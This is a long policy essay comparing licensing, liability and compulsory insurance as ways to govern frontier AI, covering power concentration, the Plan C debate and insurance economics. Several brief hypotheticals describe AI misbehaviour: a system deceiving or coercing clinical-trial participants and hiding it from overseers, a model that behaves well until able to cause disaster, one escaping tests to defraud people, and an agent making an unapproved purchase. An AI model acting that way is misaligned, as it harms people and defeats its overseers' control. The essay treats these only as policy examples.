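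Two of Howard's claims are in tension. He says that models are so easy to copy that control is pointless, but also that control would leave them in the hands of a powerful few. He tries to reconcile these claims by saying the copies would go to organisations with the money to train a model or the ruthlessness to steal one. But he also counts among the "haves" everyone who gets a copy from a friend or downloads one from hackers. If copying were that easy, licensing would fail as a safety measure, but it would not concentrate power very much.

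### Armies that need no licence

Governments usually exempt their own armed forces from the rules. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever develops them. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses power companies' reactors but not the Navy's.

In his 2025 essay, Buterin expected the exemption to extend to companies that work closely with the military. A frontier developer with a large defence contract might then escape rules that bind a university or a foreign competitor. He considers this dangerous as well as unfair, because militaries have taken frightening risks and made serious mistakes with biological research. Licensing with this exemption would not cover the developers he fears most, and it would widen the gap in power between the state and everyone else.

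Government projects that are exempt from licensing can still be run carefully. The US Navy, for example, has its own strict reactor authority and reports that it has never had a reactor accident. But a government that forbids its citizens to build a powerful AI and builds one itself gains power over them even if its model never malfunctions.

Liability has much the same gap as licensing, and the exemption is not inevitable. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments let international inspectors into military sites, and by 2023 they had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme after joining it. The chemical treaty succeeded with a ban that applied to every member, which is closer to Buterin's idea of equal limits than to a licence.

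### If nobody needs permission

The main reply is that power may become more concentrated without licensing. Frontier models already require more money, chips and data than most companies can get. If a leading company can use its AI to improve the next version, it may pull so far ahead that nobody can catch up. That company would have more power than any licensing board and would answer to nobody. A licensing board is at least limited by a statute, and courts can overrule it and a legislature can abolish it. The board could also hold back a leading company before that company became too strong to stop.

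Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argue in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that the greatest risks of a technology have historically come from the people who control it. This applies as much to the winner of an unregulated race as to a regulator.

Opponents of licensing disagree about whether the AI market would become concentrated even without it. Howard describes a feedback loop in which big AI companies get bigger, citing Google's data, chips and data centres as examples. If he is right, an unlicensed market also tends towards a few companies, and licensing would only speed this up. Naam thinks frontier AI is not a natural monopoly. He argues that customers can switch models at almost no cost, and that other people's use of a model doesn't lock them in, as it did with operating systems. He also thinks several competing companies are much safer than one, and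 that open-weight models add a further check.

Naam's description fits the market for chatbots well. It is less convincing for a company that keeps its best model for its own research, because customers cannot switch away from a model that was never sold to them. How far AI can speed up its own development therefore matters more here than how easily customers can change suppliers.

### The dispute over Plan C

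A public argument over who should have power if the AI race continues began in the autumn of 2026 with *Against SURA*, a post by the blogger Scott Alexander. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Alexander used the name for the view that companies and countries worried about AI should stop developing it whatever their competitors do, and that employees of such companies should quit.

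Alexander's first choice, Plan A, is a global pause. Plan C is for the case where there isn't one. As Buterin summarises it, the companies that take safety most seriously first widen their lead over the rest. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause and work on making one system safe. They release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

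Under this plan, one company or a small group of companies would for a time own the most powerful technology in the world and decide when it was safe to release. Alexander thinks a pause that included governments would be better but probably will not happen, and that if the careful companies stop without one, the careless ones will take their place.

thezvi agrees that the low odds of a global pause are Alexander's strongest point, but rejects the inference that careful people should therefore keep building. He regards "someone else will do it" as a bad excuse for working on something that might kill everyone. He also thinks that humanity could still be doomed after making AI do what its developers want, because current plans for using such AI are so poor. He quotes an exchange in which Oliver Habryka, another critic of Plan C, was astonished that Alexander would trust a group with a lead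 of 6 to 12 months to solve the problem on its own and then "declare the end of history". Alexander had put the chance of success at over 90 per cent for a really good version of the plan, though he expected the real world to go less well.

Buterin's objection is more directly about power. He compares Plan C with an openly nationalist plan for American dominance and finds them almost the same, because in both a group that considers itself good races ahead to act before the bad people are dangerous. He applies a test that Alexander himself popularised in the 2010s, which favours methods that work better for good people than for bad ones. Honest debate is supposed to pass the test because true claims are easier to defend. Violence fails because it works equally well for anyone. Racing to superintelligence also fails, since every group in the race can believe it is the good one.

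EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports Buterin's view that if several laboratories followed Plan C, they would start to see one another's speed or weaker safeguards as a threat, and each would have a reason to become more secretive. He also expects that decisions about AI would fall to a small circle of executives, advisers and officials.

Alexander's reply appears at length in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026). He accepts that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause, but he denies that the better side should surrender when bargaining fails. He would not ask Ukraine to stop fighting because war is evil, or one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

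Pace answers with a different comparison, in which Mexico's government learns that drug cartels are building an army to overthrow it. A second group of citizens raises its own army, planning to seize power first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it defeated the cartels, should reward the second army or arrest it too.

The two sets of examples differ in whether anyone has authority over all the competitors. No authority can make both sides in a war disarm together, so Alexander's advice not to disarm alone makes sense there. In Pace's example a government can arrest both armies, so the well-meaning army has no excuse for a coup. American AI companies competing with one another are in Pace's situation, because Congress could restrain them all. When they compete with companies in China, which Congress does not govern, their situation is closer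 to Alexander's. A national licence could therefore end a race between OpenAI and Anthropic without ending the race between countries.

Companies might also have a safer way to stop. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a pause in which a company would announce that it had stopped research on more capable models, move the staff to safety work and products, and resume training if competitors did not follow. The company would give up less of its lead than Alexander fears. But it would also define the pause and judge whether others had followed, so the public would still depend on its word.

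The exchange weakens the assumption that a world without licences has no gatekeepers. Under Plan C, a company decides who gets superintelligence and when, with no duty to publish its criteria or hear an appeal. But that does not make licensing the best alternative, since a uniform cap on compute would also slow the leading company. A badly designed licence could even combine the dangers by letting one favoured company race ahead with the state's protection.

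### Firms, states and international bodies

Much of the disagreement about concentration arises because people mean different kinds of power, and the same measure can reduce one kind while increasing another. A company has power over its customers and over competitors that depend on its technology. A state has power over companies and citizens, and an international body may have power over states.

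A national licence moves power from AI developers to the state. It may also give licensed companies more power over unlicensed ones, so a large developer can lose some independence and still gain market share. A military exemption adds to the state's power over everybody else. An unlicensed race, by contrast, leaves companies freer and may make the winner too strong for its own government to control.

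People in other countries may gain little from any of these arrangements. Congress could make American AI companies answer to American voters, but Kenyans whose hospital relied on those companies' models would still have no vote. According to EconoTimes, Buterin fears that many countries will come to depend on a few companies, whose plans for sharing the benefits of AI focus on people in their home countries and include no enforceable promises to anyone else.

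An international body could restrain a state that exempts its own army, but its rules may favour the states that wrote them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires most members to accept inspections that check whether they are diverting nuclear material to weapons. It lets the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons, with only a general duty to negotiate disarmament. The treaty has probably prevented several countries from building bombs, but it has also preserved the advantage of those that already had them.

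EconoTimes reports that Buterin has suggested a "transparent sandbox" to avoid handing control to any single company or government. The parameters of a powerful model would be physically split among several jurisdictions, making the complete set harder for any one organisation to control or seize. But if the model could run only when every part was available, each host country could switch it off for all the others.

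## Liability after harm

Liability can make developers careful without requiring them to get permission first. A company that expects to pay for a hospital's losses after a cyberattack involving its model has a reason to test the model beforehand, even if no official asks to see the results. The threat of liability works only if victims can find the company, prove their case and collect the money.

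### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, people who cause harm pay damages only if they took less care than a court considers reasonable, while under strict liability they pay however careful they were. American courts apply negligence to most accidents and keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives.

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005) sets out the theory behind strict liability and negligence. In its model, x is what someone spends on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and h is the harm an accident would do. The total cost to society is x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected cost of accidents. Strict liability makes the person who creates the risk bear that whole sum, which gives them a reason to minimize it. A negligence rule can lead to the same level of care if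 the court sets the standard correctly, because meeting the standard costs less than falling short and paying for accidents.

Negligence and strict liability differ in how often they lead people to do something dangerous. Under negligence, a sober driver who keeps to the speed limit owes nothing for hitting a pedestrian, and so has no financial reason to consider that risk before making another trip. Under strict liability, the driver has to pay for the accident, so some trips are no longer worthwhile.

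The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that negligence law would rarely make an AI company liable for deciding to build or release a model. *Your AI Breaks It?* describes a developer that runs all the standard tests, after which somebody bypasses the model's safeguards and uses it for an enormous internet scam. Weil thinks the developer would probably escape liability even if its engineers had known that the safeguards were weak. A court would ask whether the company had skipped an established precaution, but probably not whether it should have released the model at all.

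Weil therefore wants strict liability for frontier AI. American courts already apply it to uncommon activities that remain highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care, so the owner of a pet tiger is liable if it bites someone. Training a frontier model fits that description better than using a chatbot, because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. He also argues that strict liability would encourage companies to look for new safeguards, whereas negligence gives them little reason to go beyond established practice.

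Strict liability also leaves less for a court to decide. A judge or jury applying negligence must decide which precautions were worth their cost, and that decision sets a standard of conduct for the rest of the industry. Under strict liability, the court needs to establish only who caused the harm and how large it was.

### The defendants in Buterin's scheme

Buterin would place liability on users first because they decide exactly how to use an AI, while the connection between a developer's choices and the eventual harm is often unclear. He also expects user liability to favour tools over agents, because someone who has to pay for an AI's actions will probably want a system that keeps checking its instructions.

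Buterin's other reason concerns power, since a company that is liable for its customers' behaviour may demand identity documents, monitor what people do, keep its models secret or refuse to serve whole countries. He also fears that companies and governments would quietly agree to cut off certain users, as some banks have done with customers they consider risky.

Shavell describes how, in other industries, a lender that is liable for accidents a borrower causes may refuse the loan and so prevent the project. He calls such parties "gatekeepers", and a private lender can block a project as effectively as a licensing office can. Making companies liable for other people's conduct can therefore concentrate power without creating a licence.

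The usual objection to suing users is that they may be poor or anonymous. Buterin replies that the average customer of an AI company is neither, and that such customers will prefer products unlikely to get them sued. That is plausible for a bank choosing an AI agent, but it doesn't help much with a lone user trying to make a virus, who is unlikely to worry about damages. Buterin accepts that somebody with enough money to take proper care must also have a reason to do so, and he looks to deployers and developers to fill this role.

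A deployer offers a model to users as a service and can watch for misuse or withdraw the service. An open-weight model may have no deployer, because people can run it themselves. Buterin does not think this matters much, since he expects the most powerful models to be closed. If they turn out to be open, he says, deployer liability will do little good but also little harm. Developer liability has a similar weakness, although the developer of an open model can at least design it so that users must retrain it to use it in ways the developer forbade.

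He defends both kinds of liability as a "tax" on control. The law would let people build things whether or not they control them, but those who do have control would have to use perhaps 20 per cent of it for public purposes. A company that can observe and stop each use of its model would owe more than a programmer whose model is already on thousands of strangers' computers.

This treats open-weight developers gently, as d/acc advocates would want, but it also rewards a company for giving up control when control is most valuable. Suppose a developer fears lawsuits because its model could help someone make a pathogen. It could reduce its future duties by publishing the parameters, after which nobody could withdraw the model. The tax on control therefore needs a companion rule that makes publishing such a model costly in itself.

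The last and least familiar defendants Buterin considers are the owners or operators of equipment that an AI takes over and uses to cause a catastrophe. Under such a rule, a power company would owe its customers compensation if an AI broke into its computers and caused a blackout. Everyone with important equipment would then have a reason to secure it, including against AI systems whose makers no court could reach.

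This is the most distinctively d/acc part of the scheme, because it encourages defence without restricting AI. It may also be harsh on owners such as a rural clinic, which can hardly keep out an attacker that defeats professional security teams and would itself be a victim of the attack. If owners responded by moving their computing to the few cloud companies able to resist, the rule would centralise the infrastructure that d/acc advocates want to disperse. A milder version could make owners pay only when they had failed to take reasonable precautions.

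*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) supports starting with developers instead, on the principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. That is often the developer, who controls a system's design, training data and safeguards. In one example, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without his approval. The journalist contributed to the mistake by logging Operator into his grocery account, but only OpenAI could repair the safeguard that should have stopped the purchase.

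### When the harm is larger than the company

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) also compares liability with safety regulation, under which the state tells people in advance what precautions to take. He argues that the choice between them should depend on who knows more about the risk, whether those who cause harm can pay, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run.

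For frontier AI, differences in knowledge and administrative costs mostly favour liability over regulation. Developers usually know more than officials about their own models, and liability gives them a reason to act on what they know. Courts incur costs only after harm, while a regulator has to inspect harmless models as well as dangerous ones. Lawsuits are expensive, however. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

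The threat of a lawsuit is weaker when victims cannot trace the harm to its source, as after an anonymous cyberattack. A company responsible for a catastrophe may also have too few assets to pay the damages a court awards. Economists call such a company judgment-proof.

Suppose a company's model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, an expected cost to society of $100 million a year. The company could remove the risk entirely for $50 million a year, leaving society $50 million a year better off on average. But the company has only $10 billion in assets, so its own expected loss is $10 million a year, and it declines to spend $50 million to avoid that. It could make this choice even if it were careful and knew all the figures exactly.

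In Shavell's model, a company spends x on care and has a probability p(x) of causing harm h. If its assets y are smaller than h, it minimizes x + p(x)y instead of x + p(x)h, so the company in this example ignores the $90 billion it could never pay. It would need $50 billion in assets before the threat of liability alone justified the precaution. Negligence works slightly better than strict liability when a company's assets fall a little short of the harm, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. In this example negligence fails too, since the $10 million in expected liability that the company would avoid is still much less than the $50 million cost of the precaution.

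A tax could solve the problem in principle. The company could not pay $100 billion after a disaster, but it could pay $100 million a year for the risk, and it would gladly spend $50 million to remove that tax. But the government would have to estimate the risk of each model. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) treats this as a reason to prefer liability, because the danger added by a particular decision in an AI laboratory is harder to measure than a ton of carbon dioxide.

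Shavell lists other remedies, including criminal penalties and compulsory insurance. A government could also forbid companies below a certain size from doing dangerous work. That would exclude the companies least able to pay damages, but it would also exclude careful small developers and leave only the largest companies doing the work.

Without such a minimum, liability favors small developers over large ones. A start-up with $10 million risks at most $10 million, while a large company might have to pay for nearly all the harm it causes. To that extent, liability works against concentration, but it also gives large companies a reason to leave their riskiest projects to small firms with little to lose.

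*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both is generally best. In the model, regulators make mistakes because they lack information, while companies facing only liability take too little care because they may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay.

### Making companies pay for near misses

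In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil tries to get around the judgment-proof problem without relying mainly on regulators. He argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes after which compensation would be impossible. He proposes charging companies for those risks earlier, when their systems cause smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

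He would do this with punitive damages, which a court adds to a victim's ordinary compensation. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining and hides this from its overseers. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation totals $10 million. A jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives a further $20 million in punitive damages.

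Economists use a related argument to justify punitive damages. Shavell explains that if only one polluter in four gets caught, making that polluter pay four times the harm restores the proper incentive. Weil extends the argument from harms that go unpunished to harms that have not happened.

The same method could change the decision of the company with $10 billion. If near misses were 100 times as common as the catastrophe, the company would have one every ten years on average. An award of $1 billion each time would cost it $100 million a year, so a $50 million precaution that prevented both near misses and the catastrophe would pay for itself. If near misses were only twice as common, even awards that took everything the company owned would add just $20 million a year, and the company would still refuse the precaution.

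Weil acknowledges this limit. He suggests that if there were 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount, but if there were ten, they could cover only ten times that amount. Nobody knows which ratio is closer to the truth for AI. The most worrying systems might produce no near misses, because a system that could deceive its developers could behave well until it was able to cause a disaster.

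Companies might also learn to prevent small accidents without making a large one less likely. Weil raised this danger in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the proposal. He would award punitive damages only where the best precautions against the small harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. This limit is sensible, but a jury would have to answer another difficult question about an accident that never occurred.

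American law generally reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, which victims of an AI accident could seldom prove. In 2003 the Supreme Court also indicated that few punitive awards of ten or more times compensation would be constitutional, and Weil's example requires 200 times. Someone would also have to justify the 0.2 per cent figure. Weil answers that a regulator must estimate the same risks, at least implicitly, and must do so before anyone has seen how the system fails. This is a good answer to people who prefer regulation, but it does not make the jury's estimate reliable.

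Courts also cannot announce a rule until a suitable case reaches them, and a large case can take years. If AI improves very quickly, developers may make the most dangerous decisions before the first judgment. Weil wants legislatures to establish strict liability and punitive damages in advance, so that companies know what they would owe. He was still presenting both measures as a package with insurance in February 2026, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

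Even a well-designed statute would not reach everyone. Foreign developers may have no assets in the country where the harm occurs. Governments can usually claim immunity from lawsuits, and Weil notes that officials respond more to politics than to damages. Liability therefore does not resolve Buterin's worry about militaries.

Weil is one of the strongest advocates of liability, but even he would consider FDA-style approval, a form of licensing, if near misses proved unlikely. Liability works worst for catastrophes without earlier near misses.

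### Courts compared with a licensing office

Liability lacks both defining marks of a licence, because it involves neither a default ban nor a prior decision.

Courts can still influence what companies do before anyone sues. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugboats lacked one, but the court still found the omission unreasonable because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. The ruling gave other owners a reason to buy one. The paper argues that voluntary AI standards can acquire legal force in the same way, when a court treats them as evidence of reasonable care.

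A liability standard binds companies without licensing them, but they may learn exactly what the law required only after breaking it. A cautious company will do more than the law demands, and a company with good lawyers will guess better than one without. However, many judges and juries share the power to apply the standard, and they are harder for an industry to capture than a single agency.

An injunction, a court order to take a precaution or stop an activity, is closer to a licence. Shavell describes it as privately initiated regulation because a potential victim asks for it. A judge could forbid a company to offer a model until it had fixed a dangerous fault. For that company, this would resemble licensing, as a forced withdrawal under the EU's AI Act does. But someone would first have to bring and win a case, and competitors could still offer their models unless a court made an order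 against them too.

Developer liability could also discourage open-weight releases without forbidding them. A company that sells access to its model can monitor customers, repair faults and raise prices to cover expected damages, but a developer that gives its model away cannot do any of this once people have copied it. Strict liability for every later use might therefore stop a university from publishing a model that a licensing office would have approved.

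Weil thinks courts could plausibly hold an open-weight developer liable if terrorists used a modified version of its model to build a biological weapon. He does not think they could if the release helped competitors catch up and a leading company then rushed out an unsafe product that caused harm. Open-weight developers might therefore pay for some misuse by others but nothing for speeding up the race. For this reason, he suggests that direct regulation of open releases may be necessary, which would again raise the question of whether developers should need permission.

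### Dean Ball's case against tort

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, thinks courts should not govern foundation models through tort law, under which people sue for injuries. Foundation models are general-purpose models on which other companies build their products. Ball expects them to become as basic to the economy as electricity or railways, and argues that America has usually protected the providers of such technologies from liability for what their customers do.

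He thinks a developer should pay for harm from its own misconduct, such as when a model escapes during internal tests and begins to defraud people. He objects to developer liability for harm further along the chain. Suppose a start-up uses a large developer's model to build a sales agent, and a struggling company buys the agent and instructs it to be more aggressive. The agent then makes false and damaging claims about competitors. The buyer, the start-up and the developer could all bear some blame, but the injured competitors have most to gain from suing whoever is richest, probably the developer.

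Ball expects the trial to go badly for that developer. Its lawyers would have to admit that it knew about the danger and could not predict exactly what its model would write. A safety plan it had published voluntarily could become evidence against it. The jury would see the injured person but not the millions of people who each benefit a little from AI. If the developer lost, the judge's opinion could shape the whole industry even though no elected official had voted for it.

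He also fears that courts could stretch responsibility very far. His example is a failed 2025 California bill that would have let people around Los Angeles sue oil companies for wildfire damage on the ground that burning oil had changed the climate. He worries, too, that investors who secretly finance lawsuits, perhaps with a hostile government's money, could use the courts against American AI companies. In place of tort, he proposes letting developers choose certification by competing private bodies in return for protection from some lawsuits.

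Ball's example shows a weakness in suing whoever has the most money. But it is a stronger argument against making the developer pay for a customer's decision than against liability in general. Buterin's scheme would make the company that told its agent to be aggressive pay first, which might satisfy much of Ball's complaint.

Weil wrote his essays before Ball made this argument, but he addresses two parts of it. Strict liability would make the cross-examination about precautions largely irrelevant, because the developer would owe compensation however careful it had been. Weil also wants legislatures to write the rules, which would answer the complaint that nobody voted for them. He disputes that useful industries need protection. If AI's benefits exceed its risks, developers and their customers should be able to pay for the harm and still benefit, and a government that wants more of a useful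 technology can subsidise it openly. Ball would presumably reply that juries do not price risk that accurately.

The history Ball relies on also poses a problem for anyone hoping to avoid licensing. America often required railways, telephone companies and electric utilities to get official approval before they built new lines or entered new markets. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped liability for nuclear power, but nobody could run a reactor without a licence. The internet is the main exception among Ball's examples. Where liability was weak, governments often kept control in other ways, so protecting AI developers from lawsuits could strengthen the demand for a licensing agency.

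Kierans and colleagues find Price-Anderson useful as a model because the offer of a liability cap could encourage developers to adopt demanding safety standards. Weil rejects it for AI. He argues that engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to do the same for an arbitrarily capable AI, so developers should continue to bear the risk of an extreme accident.

### The law in late 2026

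People harmed by AI in the United States mostly rely on ordinary state law. They usually have to show that a company was careless and that its carelessness caused a foreseeable injury, which is difficult when several companies contributed to a product and there are few agreed standards of care. Courts have also tended to treat software as a service rather than a product, which keeps it outside the stricter rules for defective products.

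A victim's own mistakes can reduce or rule out compensation. Haykel counts five jurisdictions, including Virginia and the District of Columbia, where a victim who is even 1 per cent to blame may recover nothing. Most states reduce the award in proportion to the victim's share of the blame, and many refuse it once that share reaches about half. An AI company can therefore escape liability by persuading a jury that a harmed user gave an agent foolish instructions.

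In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim to proceed over the suicide of a teenager who had used a chatbot from Character.AI. The parties agreed to settle before trial. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system. Haykel describes the verdict as the first of its kind against a maker of automated vehicles in the United States. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that they are not responsible because an AI acted autonomously.

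Congress could change much of this. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability rules. The effect of the broader Senate draft of September 2026 on liability would depend on how demanding its duty of care was and how many state claims it overrode.

The European Commission abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, but the EU did adopt a revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) treats both as attempts to help victims who cannot see inside the systems that harmed them.

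The directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A person who suffers injury or certain losses of property or data must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer can publish a model without accepting the same liability as a company that sells one.

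The directive still differs from Weil's proposal in important ways. It imposes liability only for defective products, and a manufacturer can generally defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence could be generous to makers of a new kind of AI, whose faults may surprise everyone. The directive also compensates people for harm that has happened but does not address the risk of a larger catastrophe.

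Neither system deals well with harm that crosses borders. In Tran's example, a company in South-East Asia builds a medical chatbot on an open model from the United States. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, a local court can probably hold the local company responsible, but the American developer's liability is unsettled. A patient could win the case and still go uncompensated if the local company is the only defendant within reach and has no money.

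## Compulsory insurance

A court's award is worth little if the defendant has no money, so some supporters of liability want the law to forbid certain AI companies from operating without insurance. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo et al., 2024) recommends compulsory cover for some uses of AI and compares it with the insurance that drivers must carry. A policy would guarantee victims a minimum sum. It would also make a judgment-proof company pay for some of its risks in advance, because a careful insurer charges riskier customers more. The drawback is that the company would need an insurer's agreement before it could start operating.

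### Why a required policy looks like a licence

Suppose the law forbids developers to train a frontier model without insurance. A developer applies to an insurer, which studies the company and decides whether to sell it a policy. The insurer may refuse, or may agree only if the developer restricts who can use the model. If the insurer never replies, the developer may not begin training. The policy is in effect a licence issued by a private company, because the law bans training by default and the developer needs the insurer's approval before it can start.

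Insurers can control access to an activity even where no law requires a policy. Logue (2015), in *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate*, calls them gatekeepers for any activity that is impractical without insurance. For example, most people cannot buy a home without a mortgage, and lenders insist on homeowners' insurance. But people who can pay cash may live in an uninsured house, so the insurer's gatekeeping does not amount to licensing. A statute that made insurance compulsory would remove that option.

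Whether compulsory insurance amounts to licensing depends on how a legislature writes the law. If companies may prove in some other way that they can pay, as Weil and colleagues suggest, a rich company needs nobody's approval. If insurers must sell to everyone at a published price, nobody judges the applicant and the premium works like a tax. If the law requires someone to cover companies that every insurer rejects, no insurer can keep a company out of the market.

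### Sellers in place of officials

An insurer has different motives from a licensing official. An official who approves a model that later causes a disaster may lose their job, and gains little by approving a safe one. An insurer earns a premium from every company it accepts. If it turned away a sound developer because the founder had insulted the president, another insurer could take the business. Compulsory insurance therefore protects rivals and dissidents fairly well where many insurers compete.

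The protection is incomplete because insurers need the state's permission to do business. The National Rifle Association accused New York's financial regulator of pressing insurers to drop the group because of its views on guns. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the alleged conduct, if true, violated the group's freedom of speech. A government that could not legally refuse a licence to an AI company it disliked might similarly press insurers to drop the company.

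Insurers, like officials, pass judgment as well as setting prices. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the ways insurers control their customers' behaviour. They can adjust the premium to the risk, demand precautions, monitor the customer, refuse to sell, and refuse to pay if the customer breaks the terms. Cristian Trout has a stake in the subject, since he works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up.

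When insurers know little about a technology, Trout expects them to set premiums by cruder measures, such as a company's size and the sector that uses its products. Such a premium discourages companies from doing more of a dangerous activity but does not reward them for doing it carefully, so it is closer to a tax than to a licence. But an insurer that also demands particular precautions still judges the applicant.

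If no insurer will sell a policy, a law that requires one becomes a ban, at least for companies that cannot insure themselves. The legislature might never have intended that ban, and it would end only when insurers changed their minds. Something similar has happened without a law requiring insurance. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) recalls that insurers lost $32.5 billion in the attacks of September 11, 2001, and then limited or withdrew cover for terrorism. Major construction projects stopped because bank loans often required that cover, and the federal government had to step in.

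### Drivers and nuclear reactors

Car insurance shows how a government can make cover compulsory and still leave insurers little power to exclude anyone. Logue notes that most American states require drivers to carry a minimum amount of liability insurance. Many companies sell it, so a driver whom one company rejects can try another. Most states also have a plan that assigns drivers whom the ordinary market rejects to the state's insurers, roughly in proportion to the business each insurer does there, while Maryland created an insurer for them.

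A driver with several crashes on record will pay much more than a careful one, but can usually get a policy if they have a valid driving licence. The insurer sets the price, and the state decides who is fit to drive. States also keep the required cover low, which helps drivers afford it but means that victims may not receive full compensation. Since 2025, California has required only $30,000 of cover for the injury or death of one person, though a fatal crash can do far more harm than that.

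American nuclear power has a much stronger private gatekeeper. The Price-Anderson Act requires reactor owners to have two layers of cover, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the current amounts. The owner of each site must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, which adds about $15 billion. A possible 5 per cent surcharge would bring the total cover to more than $16 billion.

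Members pay nothing for the second layer until there is an accident, and the Congressional Research Service (2025) describes it as self-insurance by the industry. Because every owner could have to pay for another owner's mistake, they all have a reason to care how the others run their plants.

To comply with Price-Anderson, plant owners buy the first layer of cover from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance and reinsurance companies that is the only seller. In 2025 the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million, or roughly 0.2 per cent of the cover. The pool employs nuclear engineers to inspect the plants, and Trout reports that their findings affect the premium. An owner rejected by the pool would have no competing pool to approach.

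However, the pool's approval cannot replace the government's. The NRC must license a reactor before it can operate, and the Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Regulation* describes an insurance duty that falls on the holders of those licences. The NRC also decides how much private cover they need. According to the American Nuclear Society, the NRC raised the amount from $450 million to $500 million at the start of 2024.

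Drivers, too, need a licence as well as insurance. Neither example shows that insurance can replace a licensing agency, because in both cases the government had already judged the applicant. The nuclear case does suggest that insurers can sometimes judge a danger better than officials. Trout says that in the 1970s insurers estimated one serious incident for every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government report estimated one for every 20,000. The insurers' estimate was much closer.

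### How much cover to require

The minimum cover a government requires affects how careful companies are and which companies can afford to enter the market. The company in the earlier example has $10 billion in assets and a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. It can remove the risk for $50 million a year, but liability alone gives it too little reason to do so.

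If the law required cover for the whole $100 billion, an insurer would have to charge at least $100 million a year to break even. The company would then buy the precaution, provided that the insurer could check it and reduce the premium accordingly. A very large company could afford the $100 million premium, but a start-up worth $100 million with an equally dangerous model would use up everything it owned within a year. The start-up could not keep paying $50 million a year for the precaution either.

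Now suppose the law requires only $20 billion of cover, which Trout takes to be about the most that commercial insurers could provide to one company. The fair premium, which just covers the expected payout, falls to $20 million. The larger company also stands to lose its own $10 billion, which adds an expected loss of $10 million a year. The precaution would therefore save the company $30 million, so it would again decline to spend $50 million.

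More generally, let p be the annual chance of a disaster, L the required cover and y the company's assets. A precaution that removes the risk is worth buying for the company if it costs less than p(L + y), as long as L + y does not exceed the harm. The company in this example would need $40 billion of cover to break even on the precaution, twice what Trout thinks the market could provide.

| Required cover | Fair premium per year | What the precaution saves the $10 billion company per year | Premium as a share of the $100 million start-up's worth |
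|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10 million | 0% |
| $2 billion | $2 million | $12 million | 2% |
| $20 billion | $20 million | $30 million | 20% |
| $40 billion | $40 million | $50 million | 40% |
| $100 billion | $100 million | $100 million | 100% |

Actual premiums would probably be far higher than the fair premium in the example, which is 0.1 per cent of the cover. After talking to insurers, Trout expects them to charge about 6 to 10 per cent of the cover for a policy of up to a few hundred million dollars against AI catastrophes. At that rate, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, compared with an expected payout of $300,000 in the example. Even a modest requirement might therefore shut out small developers without making anyone much safer.

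A high minimum for coverage is a financial barrier, like a large tax on training runs, and governments can lower it for small companies. Trout would apply the requirement only to a few frontier developers, but says that if it covered smaller ones, the amount could rise with their activity. For reactors below 100 megawatts, an older NRC document describes private insurance combined with a government promise to pay up to $500 million. A similar promise would let small AI developers enter the market, but taxpayers would bear part of their risk, and a small company can cause a large disaster if somebody steals its model.

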